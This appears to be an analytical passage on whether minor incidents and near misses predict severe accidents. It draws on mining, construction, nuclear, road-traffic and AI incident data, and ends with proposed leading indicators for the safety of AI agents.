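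Company records from construction are less encouraging. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analysed 15 years of monthly data from ten firms. TRIR is the rate of "recordable" injuries, broadly those that need more than first aid. Their best model predicted a firm's rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, and reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data. They found no association between the rate and deaths, but they do not report the number of deaths, so it is hard to know whether the test could have detected an association.

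Their calculations do show that counts of minor injuries are noisy. A firm with 7 injuries in 980,000 working hours has a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.0. This noise hides part of any real relationship between minor injuries and severe accidents. It matters less in a comparison of 27,000 mines than in a single firm's monthly figures, which may be why the mining studies found a correlation and the construction study did not.

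### Different causes

Critics of the triangle argue that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. The breakdown by Moore and colleagues supports this view. The table shows the share of each kind of event due to each of four causes.

| Cause | Deaths | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 29% | 10% | 0.4% |
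| Roof falls | 9% | 3% | 73% |
| Slips and falls | 10% | 25% | at most 0.2% |
| Handling material | at most 1.3% | 34% | at most 0.2% |

A campaign for safer lifting could greatly reduce a mine's injury rate but save almost no lives. Reported near misses would give little warning of haulage deaths, because the list of reportable events barely covers haulage.

The mismatch can be worse in plants that handle large amounts of fuel or chemicals. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010 and killed 11, managers were on board partly to celebrate seven years without a lost-time injury.

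These cases show that a plant with a low injury rate can still be extremely dangerous, but not how often low injury rates precede disasters. People remember these cases because they ended in disaster, and many other plants with low injury rates never explode.

Accidents of different severity share more causes when they involve the same hazard. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* cites Dutch research in which every identified cause of fatal accidents also appeared in serious nonfatal ones, but in different proportions. For example, ventilation had failed in 36% of fatal explosions and 13% of nonfatal ones. An analyst would therefore do better to count incidents separately for each hazard than to combine them.

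### Near misses chosen for their potential severity

Defenders of near-miss reporting reply that the problem is counting every near miss equally. Nuclear regulators instead select events by how close they came to catastrophe. After an event, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme calculates the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core.

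Suppose a reactor loses outside power while one of its two backup generators is under repair. If the other generator fails once in 50 attempts, and operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of 20, the conditional probability of core damage is

1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000.

The programme treats an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

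In September 1977, before the programme began, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread the reactor's condition. The same combination led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The Davis-Besse event was a warning, but it is only one case, recognised in hindsight. American power reactors have had no core damage since 1979, so nobody can check statistically whether the programme's scores predict it. The scores also depend on assumed failure probabilities and on whether engineers have thought of the right accident sequences.

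Construction has more accidents to study. For *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People*, a panel of safety experts reviewed 38 incidents without knowing their outcomes. Thirteen had caused death or serious injury, 12 could have done so, and 13 had caused minor injuries. The panel recorded whether each of seven possible causes was present.

| Cause | Serious injury or death | Potentially serious | Minor injury |
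|---|---|---|---|
| No direct control of the hazard | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Work plan absent or not followed | 92% | 75% | 23% |
| Workers had become used to the risk | 77% | 75% | 85% |

A *direct control* is a safeguard that works even if someone makes a mistake, such as a solid barrier or a fall-arrest harness. The study defined an incident as potentially serious only if it had no direct control and involved at least 1,500 joules of energy, roughly that of an adult falling two metres. The match between serious and potentially serious incidents in the first row is therefore built into the definition, and it gives less support than it seems to for learning from near misses of the second kind.

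The study's design did not guarantee the similarity in the second row, but the estimate is imprecise. With only 25 cases, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.25 to 227, so a large difference is still possible. The panel looked only at past incidents, so the study does not test whether potentially serious events come before serious ones.

*Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a forecasting test. Assessors visited the sites of utility and construction firms and recorded what share of high-energy hazards had a direct control. The share averaged 54% and ranged from 17% to 92% across firms. The researchers then counted injuries over the next four months. Each additional percentage point was associated with a 3% lower rate of serious injuries per hour worked (p = 0.03).

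This is the right kind of indicator because it measures exposure to severe harm even when no one has been hurt, but the evidence for it is thin. The 31 firms reported 106 serious injuries over 22 months. If the injuries were spread evenly, only about 19 fell in the four months being predicted. The model also does not adjust for each firm's past serious injuries, which might have predicted the later ones just as well.

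Other results from the study are inconsistent. The control score predicted fewer injuries of every type in these models but showed no link with the overall injury rate in a simpler regression (p = 0.62). A second indicator was the quality of safety briefings before work, and serious injuries were more frequent where briefings were better. Bayona and colleagues suggest that firms with better briefings report injuries more fully. That is possible, but it would mean that differences in reporting can reverse the sign of an indicator's correlation with injuries, even serious ones.

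### Near-collisions on the road

Road traffic is the most developed case. Close calls are frequent, police record many of the crashes, and engineers can measure how narrowly two road users missed each other. *Time to collision* is the time until they would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. *Post-encroachment time* is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Software can calculate both from video or vehicle sensors, and analysts count the encounters in which the smallest value was below a threshold such as 1.5 seconds.

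Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a point and another reaching it. A crash has an interval of zero, so near-collisions and collisions lie on the same scale, and engineers use extreme value models to extrapolate from one to the other. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a post-encroachment time of 1.1 seconds counts as an excess of 0.4, and a crash as an excess of 1.5. The analyst fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the observed excesses and calculates the chance that one reaches 1.5. The calculation doesn't use crash records, so the analyst can use them to check the estimate.

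The invented example below is for a junction with 5,000 near-collisions a year and a scale of 0.4 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near-collision becomes a crash | Expected crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 110 | 45 |
| −0.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

If the analyst had observed 100 near-collisions and estimated the shape at −0.2, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.36 to −0.04, which includes the shape values in all three rows. Traffic engineers can narrow the interval by filming for longer, but someone studying AI disasters usually has no comparable way to collect more data.

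In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko compared such estimates with police records of right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights. At seven of them, the estimate fell within the confidence interval based on recorded crashes. The estimates were imprecise because the observation periods were short. In simulations, three to six weeks of observation gave about as much precision as four years of crash counts. The method could therefore save years of data collection, but agreement at seven of 12 junctions is promising but preliminary evidence. The comparison also covers only the number of crashes. Predicting their severity requires other information, such as the speed at impact.

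Hard braking is a cruder measure, but connected cars record it across almost the whole road network. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) reports that stretches of road with higher rates of hard braking had higher crash rates, even after adjusting for road type, traffic speed, slope and nearby ramps. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison at eight junctions with traffic lights, where hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line correlated strongly with rear-end crashes over 4.5 years. The distance may matter because hard braking closer to the line is often just a response to a changing light.

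These are correlations across places, so they can help a road authority choose which junction to rebuild. They do not show that a rise in hard braking at a junction precedes more crashes there, or that it predicts deaths.

Automated vehicles can record near-collisions continuously, but the relationships between near-collisions and crashes found for human drivers may not apply to them. An overcautious system may brake hard for a plastic bag, and a precise one may safely leave gaps that would be dangerous for a human driver. Some failures also can't be predicted from near-collisions. When a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and then dragged her, extrapolating from small gaps might have predicted the collision but not the dragging.

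### What exists for AI systems

Nobody has AI incident records comparable to the mine records, which have a fixed list of near misses, a measure of exposure and thousands of sites. Sidhu and colleagues note that no near-miss surveillance system for AI is in wide use. Automated alerts are only a partial substitute. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest.

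Public databases cannot fill the gap because journalists rarely cover small failures. The incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla matched to listed companies include only about five limited ones for every severe one, probably because severe incidents are more likely to make the news. Even for driverless cars, whose minor collisions must by law be reported, the press-based record that Abraham and colleagues examined barely tracked the official one.

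Waymo's own crash data are much better and give a ratio of about 60 injury crashes for every serious one. But they include only three serious crashes, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 290. Finding out whether the ratio is stable will take many more miles of driving, and testing whether minor crashes precede serious ones will take even more.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* uses a simulation to compare two indicators with the incident rate one month later. The indicators are the share of agents without an active owner and the share operating outside their approved configuration. The correlations ranged from −0.48 to 0.60 and were negative only in the large organisation, where the paper suggests that the incident rate levels off while the indicators keep rising.

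The simulation's event probabilities are all assumptions. They vary with an agent's clinical importance and its access to patient data. The paper describes no mechanism by which losing an owner makes an agent more likely to cause an incident. The correlations probably reflect how the series drift over the six simulated months, so they are not evidence that either indicator would give warning in a real hospital.

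Other forecasters have used real data but predicted only counts. One model, fitted to yearly totals in the AI Incident Database with a change in trend around 2021, projects six to eleven times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. In tests on 2022 to 2024, it did not beat a simple average in every year, though it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. The model breaks the total down by type of risk but not by severity. To conclude that disasters will multiply at the same rate, one has to assume a fixed ratio of minor to severe incidents, which is the least supported part of Heinrich's triangle.

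An analyst could also test whether malfunction reports for a medical device that uses AI predict a recall of that device in the most serious class. Regulators grade recalls by the danger to patients. American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, so the records include near misses.

If incident reports predicted recalls, the result would be hard to interpret, because manufacturers and regulators use the same reports to decide on recalls. The reports could predict recalls perfectly without predicting injuries. A better test would be whether the reports improve predictions of later deaths and serious injuries per use of the device, compared with a baseline that includes past injuries. The analyst would first have to find out how often hospitals use each device.

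For AI agents, the construction studies suggest measuring control of the most dangerous capabilities instead of counting every error. An operator could record what share of its agents with access to payments or critical systems have a safeguard that works even when the model misbehaves. It could also score near misses as nuclear regulators do, by estimating the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed. The break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold, but it would probably score high. It is unknown whether either measure predicts severe harm from agents, and an operator would have to test this by comparing the measure with later losses.
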